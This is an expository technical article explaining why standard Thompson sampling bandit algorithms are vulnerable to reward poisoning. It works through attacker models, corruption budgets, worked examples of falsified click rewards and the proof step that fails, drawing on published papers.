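# Why standard Thompson sampling is vulnerable to reward poisoning

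## Thompson sampling and what an attacker can change

The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options of unknown value. In each round, a learner picks one option and sees how well it did, but never finds out how the others would have done. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several levers with unknown payouts can find the best one only by playing, and pays for the bad pulls. Clinical trials were an early reason for statisticians to study the problem. Companies now use bandit algorithms to pick advertisements, search results and news articles.

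*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its attacks with a news site that must decide which article to put at the top of its front page. Each visitor is one round, and T is the number of visitors. Each article is an arm, and showing it to a visitor is pulling that arm. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. Each arm i has a fixed mean reward μᵢ, here its true click rate, which the site does not know.

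Suppose article A has a click rate of 0.6 and article B one of 0.4. (Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic easy.) The gap of an arm, written Δᵢ, is the best arm's mean minus its own, so B has a gap of 0.2. Regret adds up the gaps over the whole run:

regret after T rounds = Σᵢ Δᵢ × (expected number of pulls of arm i)

Showing B instead of A to a thousand visitors loses the site 200 clicks on average. A site that tossed a coin between A and B for every visitor would lose 0.1 clicks per visitor on average, so its regret after T visitors would be 0.1T. Without interference, a low-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per visitor shrinks toward zero.

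Always showing the article with the best record so far does not achieve this. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) simulated that rule on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it did not always settle on the best arm. If the rule starts with the worst arm and gets two successes in its first two tries, it can stay there, because that arm's estimate settles near 0.7 while the untried arms remain at their starting estimate of 0.5.

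### The algorithm in its two usual forms

Thompson sampling avoids this trap by choosing at random, with odds that depend on how uncertain each arm still is. Thompson, who worked at Yale on comparing treatments from small samples, introduced the idea in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (1933). Academics largely ignored it, though several rediscovered it, until two articles around 2010 showed that it performs well in practice. Russo and colleagues (2017) list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

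For each arm the algorithm keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the arm's unknown mean given the rewards seen so far. With yes/no rewards the posterior is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. One round goes like this in the version that Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, analysed:

1. Give each article with S clicks and F non-clicks so far the posterior Beta(S+1, F+1). An article that nobody has seen gets Beta(1, 1), which is flat: every click rate is equally likely.
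2. Draw one random number from each article's posterior.
3. Show the article with the highest draw.
4. If the visitor clicks, add 1 to that article's S; if not, add 1 to its F. Leave the other articles alone.

The mean of Beta(S+1, F+1) is (S+1)/(S+F+2), close to the observed click rate, and the distribution narrows as the article is shown more often. Each draw is a plausible click rate for the article, not a simulated click. For rewards between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of an article that a visitor reads, Agrawal and Goyal use a weighted coin toss, so that a reward of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7. This keeps the average reward the same, so their analysis applies unchanged.

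The other form uses a normal distribution and suits rewards on any scale, such as minutes of reading or money earned. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, work with this one. An arm with k pulls gets a normal posterior with

mean = (sum of the arm's rewards)/(k+1), variance = 1/(k+1).

An untried arm therefore has mean 0 and variance 1. The extra 1 in the denominator comes from the prior, which acts like one extra observation of zero. After a few dozen pulls, the posterior mean is nearly the plain average of the rewards. The drawing and choosing steps are the same as before. The variance depends only on the number of pulls, not on how widely the rewards vary.

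### Why it works when the rewards are honest

An example from Russo and colleagues carries over to the news site. Article A has 600 clicks from 1,000 showings, B has 400 from 1,000, and a new article C has 2 from 5. Thompson sampling then shows A about 82% of the time, C about 18%, and B practically never. B and C have the same observed click rate, so the whole difference lies in the width of the posteriors. C's posterior, Beta(3, 4), has a standard deviation of about 0.17, and a draw above 0.6 is nothing unusual. B's has a standard deviation of about 0.015, which puts 0.6 some thirteen standard deviations away. (With normal posteriors C would get even more attention, about 26% of the showings, because five pulls leave a standard deviation of 0.41.)

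Each of these percentages is also the probability, given the data, that the article is the best of the three. As the site shows an uncertain article more often, the new data correct its percentage. If C's true click rate is 0.4, its chance of being shown falls well below one in a thousand after 100 showings with 40 clicks. If the true rate is 0.7, C's posterior shifts upward and the site comes to show C to most visitors. A good article that has bad luck early on still gets more chances, because a posterior based on few showings is wide and sometimes produces the highest draw.

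Thompson sampling long lacked a strong proof of low regret, until Agrawal and Goyal gave the first logarithmic bounds. For two arms with gap Δ, the expected regret is at most of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. Going from a million visitors to a trillion only doubles ln T. Their two-arm proof starts once the worse arm has been pulled 24 ln T/Δ² times. By then its draws almost always land close to its true mean μ₂, so the learner pulls the best arm whenever that arm's draw exceeds roughly μ₂. If p is the chance of such a draw, the expected wait between two pulls of the best arm is 1/p − 1 rounds. As unpoisoned rewards accumulate, the best arm's observed success rate approaches its true mean, p approaches 1, and the expected wait approaches zero.

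A year later, in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013; journal version 2017), Agrawal and Goyal proved regret bounds that do not depend on the gaps. With N arms, the bound is of order √(NT ln T) for the Beta form and √(NT ln N) for the normal form, and they showed that the second cannot be improved. All of these theorems hold for any fixed set of click rates, even if the prior is wrong, but they require every observed reward to be an independent draw from the distribution of the arm that the learner pulled.

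### The attacker between the visitor and the learner

Reward poisoning breaks that last condition. In round t, the visitor produces a true reward, an attacker adds some amount cₜ to it, and the learner receives only the sum. The attacker does not change the articles, the algorithm or its random draws. But standard Thompson sampling computes its posteriors as if every reward it receives were true, so false rewards bias them.

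Jun and colleagues point to two places where this could happen on a large site, which typically uses separate systems to choose articles, collect clicks and update its policy. One is the step that joins a click to the article shown, and the other is the transfer of the joined records to the module that updates the policy. An attacker may not need access to either. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad gets the space. On the news site, the same methods could keep an important story from certain readers, or show readers of one political camp only articles that confirm their views. Jun and colleagues present these as possible attacks, not as incidents.

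The models differ most in what the attacker knows when making the change. A strong attacker sees which article the site showed, and usually the visitor's real response, before choosing cₜ. A weak attacker must fix the changes for every article before the site makes its draw. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, this weak attacker still knows all past choices, the reward that every arm would give in the current round, and the probabilities with which the learner will choose, but not the result of the draw. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, also have the attacker choose before the draw. The terms vary somewhat between papers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call such an attacker "medium" and use "weak" for one who cannot react to the learner at all. Di and Gu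 (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, divide attackers only into strong and weak.

Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021) observe in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that the distinction between a strong attacker, who sees the current pull before acting, and a weak one, who does not, disappears for a deterministic algorithm, since anyone who knows the history can work out the next pull. The distinction matters for Thompson sampling because it draws at random. Xu, Wang and Singh argue that the strong attacker is the realistic one, because a malicious reader sees the recommended article before deciding how to respond. That seems right, and it also fits click fraud, since a bot that targets one ad has to see the ad before it can decline to click. The weak attacker is still worth studying because a strong attacker can copy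 anything a weak one does, which makes an attack that works without seeing the pull more worrying.

Papers also differ in how much they let an attacker change a single reward. Lykouris and colleagues keep every altered reward between 0 and 1, Di and Gu limit each change to at most 1, and Jun and colleagues allow changes of any size. Click rewards are limited automatically, because the Beta form can't use a reward of −50. The normal form accepts any number unless the site first clips rewards to a valid range.

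### Budgets, and what counts as a successful attack

The corruption budget C limits how much the attacker may change the rewards over the whole run. In most papers, it bounds the sum of the absolute changes, so that Σ|cₜ| ≤ C. In others, it bounds the number of corrupted rounds, whatever the size of each change. Turning a hundred clicks into non-clicks uses 100 units of the budget under both definitions, but lowering a single reward by 100 uses 100 under the first and only 1 under the second. When all rewards stay between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed the count.

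A weak attacker may change rewards that the learner never sees, so any measure of the attack has to specify how to count those changes. Lykouris and colleagues count the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy count a round as corrupted if any arm's reward changes. Under either rule, the same tactic can require a much larger budget from a weak attacker than from a strong one. Suppose the site shows article A to only 50 of 10,000 visitors, and the attacker wants A never to receive a click. A strong attacker waits for those 50 showings and cancels about 30 clicks. A weak attacker can't tell which 50 visitors will see A, so it has to cancel every click A would have received if shown, about 6,000 in total. Wang and colleagues make the general point that, for this tactic over T rounds, a strong attacker may need a budget that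 grows only like log T, while a weak attacker needs one proportional to T.

| Work | When the attacker acts | Limit on a single change | What the budget or cost measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | after the pull (strong) | none | sum of absolute changes |
| Xu, Wang and Singh | after the pull (strong) | none stated | sum of absolute changes |
| Di and Gu | after the pull (strong) | at most 1 | sum of absolute changes |
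| Lykouris and colleagues | before the pull (weak) | altered reward stays in [0, 1] | sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm |
| Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy | before the pull (weak) | altered reward stays in [0, 1] | number of rounds with any change |

Regret under attack is normally calculated from the true rewards. This suits the news site, because a visitor has still read the article when an attacker forges a non-click. Lykouris and colleagues use the altered rewards instead. Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) also mention this option in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. If the budget C is defined as in Lykouris and colleagues, the two regret totals differ by at most 2C, so as long as C grows more slowly than T, the choice does not affect whether regret grows in proportion to T.

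The usual test of an attack uses that last comparison. An attacker who can falsify a large enough fixed share of all rewards will defeat any learner, so such an attack would reveal nothing specific to Thompson sampling. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy therefore call an algorithm vulnerable if, on some set of arms, an attacker whose budget grows more slowly than T can make the expected regret grow in proportion to T. Jun and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the attacker succeeds only if the learner pulls a suboptimal target arm in T − o(T) rounds, meaning all but a vanishing share of them. This implies linear regret, because every pull of the target adds its gap to the regret.

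If article B is the target and the site has a million visitors, the site loses nearly 200,000 clicks when an attack succeeds in this stronger sense. A budget of √T would be 1,000 altered clicks, and a budget of ln T would be about 14. The definition covers only growth rates and ignores the constants that multiply terms like √T and ln T. These constants can be large when the target's click rate is low or the site has many articles.

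## How false rewards make the learner abandon the best arm

Standard Thompson sampling recovers from unlucky but genuine rewards, but whether it is harmed by a few false ones depends on which arm they hit. Xu, Wang and Singh note that an attacker can make the learner underestimate the best arm or overestimate the others. Overestimating another arm loses the learner about as much reward as the attacker added, while underestimating the best arm can lose it hundreds of times more.

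### A lower mean with the same variance

If an attacker removes a total of C from the rewards of an arm with k pulls, the mean of the arm's normal posterior falls by C/(k+1). The variance stays at 1/(k+1) because it depends only on the number of pulls. The posterior is therefore as narrow as it would be without the attack, but it is centered on a wrong value. The mean has shifted by C/√(k+1) posterior standard deviations.

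False rewards would do less damage if an arm's posterior variance grew when its observed rewards were erratic. A reward of −50 among rewards near 0.6 would then widen the arm's posterior, and Thompson sampling keeps trying arms with wide posteriors.

Now suppose a rival arm has so many pulls that its draws hardly vary. If the attacked arm's posterior mean lies g below the rival's, the attacked arm wins only when its draw lands at least g above its own mean. The chance of that is about

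Φ(−g√(k+1)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Suppose article A on the news site has 60 clicks from 99 showings, which gives it a posterior mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Article B's click rate is well established at 0.4. An attacker who cancels some of A's clicks changes A's chances of being shown as follows.

| Clicks cancelled | A's posterior mean | Chance that A wins the next draw | Expected rounds until A's next showing |
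|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 98% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 50% | 2 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 0.003% | about 31,600 |

The first 20 cancelled clicks only bring A level with B. The last 20 make A appear about 700 times less often, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks quickly.

The waiting times in the last column are long because A's posterior changes only when the learner pulls A. After a thousand rounds without a pull, the posterior has the same mean and variance, and A has the same tiny chance of being chosen. Data about B do not update A's posterior, since the algorithm treats the arms as unrelated.

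A learner would be much harder to fool if it received some honest feedback on every arm, whichever one it chose. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its attack under the assumption that honest feedback comes only from the chosen arm, and notes that unsolicited feedback would dilute the false data. On the news site, unsolicited feedback might come from readers who find article A through a search engine. If the amount of such feedback grew in proportion to T, the attacker might have to inject false data in proportion to T as well, but if it grew more slowly, the attack would still need little false data relative to T.

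### The price of keeping an arm out

If an arm wins a draw with probability 1/T, the learner can expect to pull it about once more in a run of T rounds. That is a reasonable definition of having driven the arm out. For large x, Φ(−x) is roughly e^(−x²/2), which equals 1/T when x = √(2 ln T). The attacker therefore has to push the arm's posterior mean about √(2 ln T) standard deviations below the rival's. For a million rounds this comes to 5.3 standard deviations. (The approximation is slightly pessimistic for the attacker, and the exact figure is 4.8.)

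If the arm's honest mean was Δ above the rival's, the attacker must remove a total of about

C ≈ (k+1)Δ + √(2(k+1) ln T).

Both terms grow with k, so it pays to strike early. If the attacker can change a single reward without limit, the cheapest plan is one large reduction of the very first reward. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, analyses a version of the algorithm that pulls every arm once at the start and uses a variance of 1/k instead of 1/(k+1). After one pull the variance is 1, and the cost becomes

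C ≈ Δ + √(2 ln T).

With a gap of 0.2, this is about 5.5 for a million rounds and 7.6 for a trillion. (In the version with k+1, the square-root term is about 1.4 times as large.) The estimate grows at the right rate, because Zuo proved upper and lower bounds that both grow like √(ln T), apart from a much smaller factor. In a simulation with two arms and a million rounds, where the gap and the noise in the rewards were both 0.1, the attacker changed the rewards by a total of 13.0, and the learner never pulled the better arm more than twice. That total is more than twice the estimate because the attacker doesn't know when the run will end and so leaves a wide safety margin.

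A site that accepts only rewards between 0 and 1 rules out this single blow. The worst the attacker can then do is to turn every reward of the arm into 0. After k zeros, the normal posterior has mean 0, so it lies μ below a rival whose mean is μ. Setting μ√(k+1) equal to √(2 ln T) gives

k ≈ 2 ln T/μ².

To make the learner abandon article A for article B (click rate 0.4) for a million rounds, an attacker has to corrupt about 173 showings of A. This means cancelling about 104 clicks, since the other 69 visitors would not have clicked anyway. If B had a click rate of 0.8, corrupting about 43 showings would be enough.

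The Beta form takes far fewer false rewards to poison than the normal form. After k zeros, the arm's posterior is Beta(1, k+1), and the chance that a draw exceeds a rival's mean μ is exactly (1−μ)^(k+1). With μ = 0.4 and a million rounds, this chance falls to about one in a million after 26 zeros, compared with 173 for the normal form. The normal form in effect assumes that rewards have a standard deviation of 1, at least twice that of click-or-no-click rewards, so its posterior narrows slowly. The extra width makes poisoning harder but wastes some pulls when the rewards are honest.

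Starting late also means the attacker must cancel more clicks. Suppose the attacker leaves A alone for its first 10,000 showings, in which it earns about 6,000 clicks, and then cancels every later click. With normal posteriors, A reaches the same one-in-a-million chance after about 6,700 further showings, in which the attacker must cancel about 4,000 clicks.

Zeng, He and colleagues measured how the timing of fake rewards affects UCB, a bandit algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. Their attacker can add fake records to the learner's history but cannot alter genuine rewards. With ten arms and a million rounds, well-timed injections made UCB choose the attacker's target arm 99.68% of the time. When the same fake rewards were injected in the same numbers but at random times, UCB chose that arm 0.02% of the time.

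They proved a result for Thompson sampling that fits the calculation above. Once an arm's average reward is far enough below the target arm's, the learner will, with high probability, not pull that arm again for a long time, until a round that comes exponentially later as the arm's record count grows. Invented records add to this count. They both lower the arm's posterior and narrow it without the learner pulling the arm, whereas an attacker who only alters genuine rewards has to wait for a pull.

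### Six false zeros in 50,000 rounds

Yes/no rewards make the arithmetic simple enough to follow round by round. The example below is an original calculation that uses the setting of a simulation by Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, with two arms whose success rates are 0.9 and 0.8, and T = 50,000. A strong attacker turns every reward of the first arm into 0. For simplicity, the example treats the second arm's rate of 0.8 as known, so the learner pulls the first arm exactly when the draw for the first arm exceeds 0.8.

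After k zeros, that happens with probability 0.2^(k+1), and the expected wait for the next pull is 5^(k+1) rounds.

| Zeros on record for the first arm | Expected rounds until its next pull | Chance of the same record with honest rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | certain |
| 1 | 25 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 125 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 625 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 1 in 100,000 |
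| 6 | 78,125 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first six pulls of the best arm take about 19,500 rounds on average. The expected wait for the seventh is longer than the whole 50,000-round run, so the attacker typically has to falsify six or seven rewards. In all the other rounds the learner pulls the second arm and loses 0.1 on average, which adds up to a regret of about 5,000. Without an attack, the leading term of Agrawal and Goyal's regret bound for yes/no rewards is about 24 for these two arms.

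Treating the second arm's mean as known leaves out some early pulls of the first arm. While the second arm's posterior is still wide, its draws sometimes fall well below 0.8, which makes the learner more likely to pull the first arm. Once the second arm has a couple of thousand pulls, the error from this simplification is only a few percent. The attacker may need one or two more false zeros, and the regret hardly changes.

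In the simulation by Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, a weak attacker set the rewards of both arms to 0 for the first 34 rounds. For the next 66, it gave the second arm a reward of 1 and the first arm 0. It did nothing after round 100, yet Thompson sampling almost never returned to the first arm in the remaining 49,900 rounds.

If the learner split the first 34 rounds about evenly, each arm had about 17 zeros, and the first arm's chance of drawing a sample above 0.8 was 0.2^18, or about one in four trillion. The 66 false successes all went to the second arm and raised its average back to about 0.8, close to its true rate.

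### When the attack stops

Suppose the strong attacker leaves after six false zeros and every later reward is honest. The learner still waits an expected 78,125 rounds before it pulls the first arm again. That pull has a 90% chance of success. A success changes the posterior to Beta(2, 7) and raises the chance of a draw above 0.8 to about 1 in 12,000, which shortens the next expected wait to about 12,000 rounds. Five successes in a row would shorten it to about 256 rounds.

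Most of the delay comes before the first few unpoisoned rewards, when luck matters a great deal. If the first unpoisoned pull fails, which happens one time in ten, the expected wait rises to 390,625 rounds.

A full recovery takes longer. After n honest pulls with the usual 90% success rate, the posterior mean is (0.9n + 1)/(n + 8). This exceeds 0.8 only when n is greater than 54, so it takes about 54 honest pulls to outweigh six false zeros.

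Given enough rounds, the learner does return to the best arm. If the attack ended after six zeros and the run continued forever, the learner would choose the second arm in a little over 200,000 rounds on average before settling on the first. The regret from those rounds is about 20,000, which is large but fixed. Over a billion rounds it is negligible, and one could object that the algorithm has survived the attack.

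Thompson sampling withstands the attack only if the attacker's budget stays fixed as the run gets longer. Each additional false zero multiplies the expected wait before the learner tries the best arm again by five, so the attacker needs only one more each time the run becomes five times longer. The required budget therefore grows only like ln T, where T is the length of the run, which is well within the definition of a successful attack.

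### Why false praise wears off

Adding to the worse arm's rewards has a very different effect from this attack, because the learner keeps pulling the inflated arm and so corrects the error. Suppose the attacker adds a total bonus of B to the rewards of an arm whose true mean is Δ below the best. After n pulls, the bonus raises the arm's average by B/n. As long as the arm looks best, the learner keeps pulling it, and every pull adds an uncorrupted reward to the record. Once n exceeds about B/Δ, the remaining error is smaller than the gap, and the better arm has the higher average again. By then the learner has made about B/Δ bad pulls, each adding Δ to its regret, so the extra regret is about B.

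In the example above, six false zeros for the first arm reduce the learner's total reward by 5,000. Six false successes for the second arm would reduce it by only about 6, because their effect would wear off after roughly 60 pulls.

The learner mostly pulls arms that look good, so it soon corrects an estimate that is too high. It rarely pulls arms that look bad, so an estimate that is too low can persist for the rest of the run. An attacker who wants to keep the worse arm on top only by raising its rewards has to add about Δ at every pull, or ΔT in total, which is no longer a small budget.

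Real manipulators nevertheless often use praise. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, describe Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. They ask when an attacker with a limited budget should do the same. The answer depends on how many false rewards suppression requires. With rewards between 0 and 1, driving out one rival takes about 2 ln T/μ² zeros, where μ is now the mean of the arm the attacker wants to promote. That number is small when μ is 0.8 but becomes very large when μ is close to 0, because there is almost no room to push the rivals below μ.

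False rewards of 1 for the target arm help the attacker by raising the average that rival arms must beat. Suppose the target's true mean is 0 and the attacker wants to keep its average near a small value ρ for T rounds. This takes about ρT false rewards of 1, planted at the start, because the genuine zeros that follow keep pulling the average down. Suppressing each rival then takes about 2 ln T/ρ² false zeros. A higher ρ requires more false 1s but fewer false zeros, and the total is lowest when the attacker uses twice as many 1s as zeros. For one rival and a million rounds, the best ρ is about 0.038, which requires some 38,000 false 1s for the target and 19,000 false zeros for the rival. This total of about 57,000 is far more than the 173 false zeros needed when the target's true mean is 0.4, but it is under 6% of the rounds, and that share shrinks as T grows.

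Zeng, Poon and colleagues derived the same two-to-one split for an attacker who plants records before the learner starts. The attack's total cost grows as T^(2/3) times a smaller factor that depends on the number of arms and ln T. For UCB, they proved that any attack with close to the lowest possible cost must use this split. For Thompson sampling, they constructed an attack with this cost but did not prove that a lower cost is impossible.

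The attack was also tested on film ratings, with four stars or more counted as a success. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 successes among 669 ratings, and it competed against some of the most-rated films in the collection. After the attack, Thompson sampling chose *Glitter* in every round of every repetition.

When the target arm is already good, giving it false successes is inefficient. In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.8, holding the second arm's average at 0.9 would reduce the number of false zeros needed from about six to four, but it would require about 5,000 false successes.

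### The step of the regret proof that fails

The theorems from the previous section guarantee low regret, so false rewards must invalidate a step in their proofs. We can identify the exact step that fails in Agrawal and Goyal's 2013 proof.

As in their earlier two-arm proof, p is the probability that the best arm's next draw is high enough, here above a threshold y between the two means. The proof then goes like this:

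1. In any round where the worse arm's average and draw are not unusually high, the chance of pulling it is at most (1−p)/p times the chance of pulling the best arm.
2. The value of p changes only when the learner pulls the best arm, so at most 1/p − 1 such pulls of the worse arm come between two pulls of the best one, on average.
3. The expected value of 1/p is never very large, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the best arm's pulls accumulate. The total number of bad pulls from this source therefore stays bounded.
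4. The worse arm's average and draw are seldom unusually high, so the remaining rounds add only a logarithmic number of bad pulls.

False rewards break only the third step. The first step holds for any history of rewards, true or false, because it uses only the randomness of the current draws. The second step also holds, but it now helps the attacker, because p stays low until the learner pulls the best arm again.

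To bound the expected value of 1/p after j pulls of the best arm, Agrawal and Goyal write it as a sum over the possible numbers of successes s:

E[1/p] = Σₛ f(s)/F(s).

Here f(s) is the probability of s successes in j honest pulls, and F(s) is the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds y after s successes and j − s failures. The denominator can be tiny. If all j pulls fail, it is (1−y)^(j+1). What keeps the sum small is that an honest arm rarely fails so often. The all-failures term is

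(1−μ₁)^j/(1−y)^(j+1),

and because the best arm's mean μ₁ is greater than y, the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator.

With means of 0.9 and 0.8, and y set to 0.8 for simplicity, this term is 5 × 0.5^j, the product of the last two columns of the table above. Six zeros cause a wait of 78,125 rounds, but honest rewards produce them with a probability of only one in a million. Summing over all possible records gives an expected wait of 5 rounds at the start and about 4.2 after three honest pulls.

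If an attacker turns every reward from the best arm into 0, a record of all zeros, which would otherwise be rare, becomes certain. The sum then has only one term, with numerator 1, so the expected wait after j pulls becomes 1/(1−y)^(j+1). For y = 0.8, this is 625 rounds after three pulls, and each further pull multiplies it by five.

Falsely raising the worse arm's rewards affects the fourth step instead. A total bonus of B can keep that arm's average above a given threshold for about B/d additional pulls, where d is the distance between the threshold and the arm's true mean. These pulls add to regret, whereas lowering the best arm's rewards multiplies it, so regret can stay low if the best arm's rewards are not altered.

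### False rewards as a false prior

A Beta posterior contains only two numbers and no record of where they came from. After k false zeros, the first arm has the posterior Beta(1, k+1). From then on, the learner behaves exactly as if it had never pulled the arm and had started with Beta(1, k+1) as its prior, which contains k more failures than the original prior. In the normal form, removing a total of C from an arm's rewards likewise has the same effect as starting with a prior mean of −C instead of 0.

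Research on badly chosen priors therefore applies to poisoned learners, at least after the attack. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) studied how the algorithm's regret depends on the prior probability of the truth. Their main setting has two arms and two candidate models of the world, one of which is true. If the prior gives the true model a small probability p, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p). Their upper bound assumes that no single reward can change the odds between the models by more than a constant factor.

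A proof that the bound cannot be improved in general uses a case that closely resembles a suppressed arm. The second arm has a success rate of 1/2 under both descriptions, while the first arm's rate is slightly higher under the true description and slightly lower under the false one. Pulling the second arm therefore gives the learner no evidence about which description is correct, and a learner that puts most of its probability on the false one will mostly pull the second arm.

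Suppose the first arm's success rate is either 0.75 or 0.25, a gap large enough to make the effect of an attack easier to see, and the true rate is 0.75. The learner pulls this arm with probability p, its current probability that the rate is 0.75, so the expected wait until the next pull is 1/p rounds. Each success divides the odds against the true rate by three, and each failure multiplies them by three. When rewards are honest, three quarters of pulls succeed, so the odds change by an average factor of 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1. If an attacker turns every reward into a failure, the odds triple with each pull. Starting from even odds, twelve false failures raise the expected wait to 531,442 rounds.

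Liu and Li proved that the average factor is 1 whenever rewards are honest, for any finite or countable set of candidate descriptions. The expected value of 1/p therefore stays the same from one round to the next, which makes 1/p a martingale. By a standard inequality for martingales, honest rewards have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever making 1/p a thousand times its starting value. The attacker in the example causes an increase that large with seven false zeros.

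The bound √(T/p) also agrees with the earlier estimate of what suppression requires. If p falls to 1/T, the bound equals T, so the regret may grow in proportion to the length of the run. In the example with 0.75 and 0.25, lowering p to 1/T takes about ln T/ln 3 false zeros, or about 13 for a million rounds.

The usual regret theorems hold even when the prior is wrong, but *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) explains why they give less protection than they seem to. Those theorems fix the prior first and then let T grow, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. In the hardest cases, the prior probability of the truth shrinks as T grows, so the learner loses more and more before that happens. An attacker can create such a case by adding a few more false zeros for a longer run.

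## The view that the fault lies in trusting average rewards

Standard Thompson sampling can stop choosing the best arm after a handful of that arm's rewards are falsely reported as zero. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy blame the fact that, like most classical bandit algorithms, it uses only each arm's average reward and number of pulls. They call such algorithms mean-based and regard this trait as a core flaw. The number of pulls shows how large the random error in an average is likely to be, but it doesn't reveal the bias that false rewards add, so the learner makes no allowance for that bias.

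Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, had reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting, where the learner receives records in a batch and the attacker wants to control only its next choice. They treated Thompson sampling as a separate case, "beyond empirical means", and found it vulnerable too. Xu and colleagues put Thompson sampling in the same class as the other algorithms and let the learner keep choosing and learning after the attack.

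### Three conditions and a theorem

An algorithm is mean-based if it meets three conditions:

1. The probability of pulling each arm depends only on the average rewards and pull counts of all the arms.
2. Raising an arm's average, with everything else unchanged, never makes the learner less likely to pull it.
3. If an arm's average is below the highest one, more pulls at the same average never make the learner more likely to pull it.

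Thompson sampling meets the first two. With yes/no rewards, an arm with n pulls and average m has nm successes and n(1−m) failures, so n and m determine its Beta posterior. For the same n, a higher average means more successes and fewer failures, which shifts the draws upward.

Xu and colleagues assert the third condition for Thompson sampling without proving it, and it can fail when an arm has few pulls. Suppose a rival has one success in one pull. An arm with 4 successes in 5 pulls beats it in 54% of draws, but an arm with 40 in 50 beats it in 62%, although both arms average 0.8 and the rival averages 1. The prior causes this by pulling the rival's posterior mean down to 2/3. The condition holds exactly for two arms in the version that Zeng, He and colleagues attack, where each draw comes from a normal distribution with the arm's plain average as its mean and 1/n as its variance. The Beta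 form is still vulnerable despite the exceptions, because Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem for it directly.

The general theorem covers every mean-based algorithm that has low regret without an attack. For each one, there is a set of arms on which a weak attacker can make the expected regret grow in proportion to T by corrupting a number of rounds that grows more slowly than T. The low-regret assumption is necessary because a learner that ignores rewards and always picks at random meets all three conditions for being mean-based, but corrupted rewards cannot change its choices.

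The proof compares three problems with two arms each. In the attacked problem, the best arm always gives a reward of 1, and the target arm's rewards average 1/2. The attacker first sets every reward to 0, then sets the target's rewards to 1 and the best arm's to 0, and then stops altering rewards. Xu and colleagues have to show that the learner mostly pulls the target while its rewards are set to 1, and that it rarely returns to the best arm afterwards.

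The proof of the first of these claims uses a reversed problem, in which the target gives a reward of 1 and the other arm gives 0. In this problem, the attacker only changes the opening rewards to 0. Until the attacker stops in the attacked problem, the learner receives the same rewards in both problems, so it must behave the same way. If it soon settles on the target in the reversed problem, it also does so in the attacked problem. If it doesn't, its regret in the reversed problem is already linear after a small attack, which proves the theorem.

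The other claim rests on a problem without an attacker, where one arm always gives a reward of 1/8 and the other always gives 1/4. With probability one half, which is enough for a statement about expected regret, a learner with low regret pulls the 1/8 arm at most k times, where k grows more slowly than T. The attacker chooses the length of the opening so that the best arm gives at least 7k rewards of zero. Even k perfect rewards after the attack can't raise that arm's average above 1/8, while the target's average stays above 1/4. The best arm has a lower average and more pulls than the 1/8 arm had, so by conditions 2 and 3 the learner is no more likely to pull it. The learner therefore pulls it fewer than k more times, and the expected regret is at least T/16.

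The opening of the attack lasts 14k rounds, so the number of rounds the attacker corrupts depends on how much the learner explores. The bound on this number grows like ln T for UCB and Thompson sampling. It grows roughly like εT for ε-greedy, which picks an arm at random in a fixed fraction ε of the rounds and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward.

### An attack that never looks at the pulls

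Earlier attacks on bandit algorithms relied on seeing each pull, and the known robust algorithms had guarantees only against weak attackers. Thompson sampling might therefore have been safe against a weak attacker, who can't predict its random draws.

Random choices can protect a learner from corruption. When the corruption budget C is known, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of an algorithm and use one of them in only a random 1/C of the rounds. A weak attacker can't target those rounds, so most of the corruption misses that copy. With 99% probability, that copy receives at most 7.6 units of corruption while it is still comparing arms, however large C is.

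The random draws of Thompson sampling decide which arm the learner pulls, but every observed reward goes into the same set of posteriors, so the draws don't keep any data out of an attacker's reach. A weak attacker who falsifies the rewards of all the arms at once doesn't need to know the draw.

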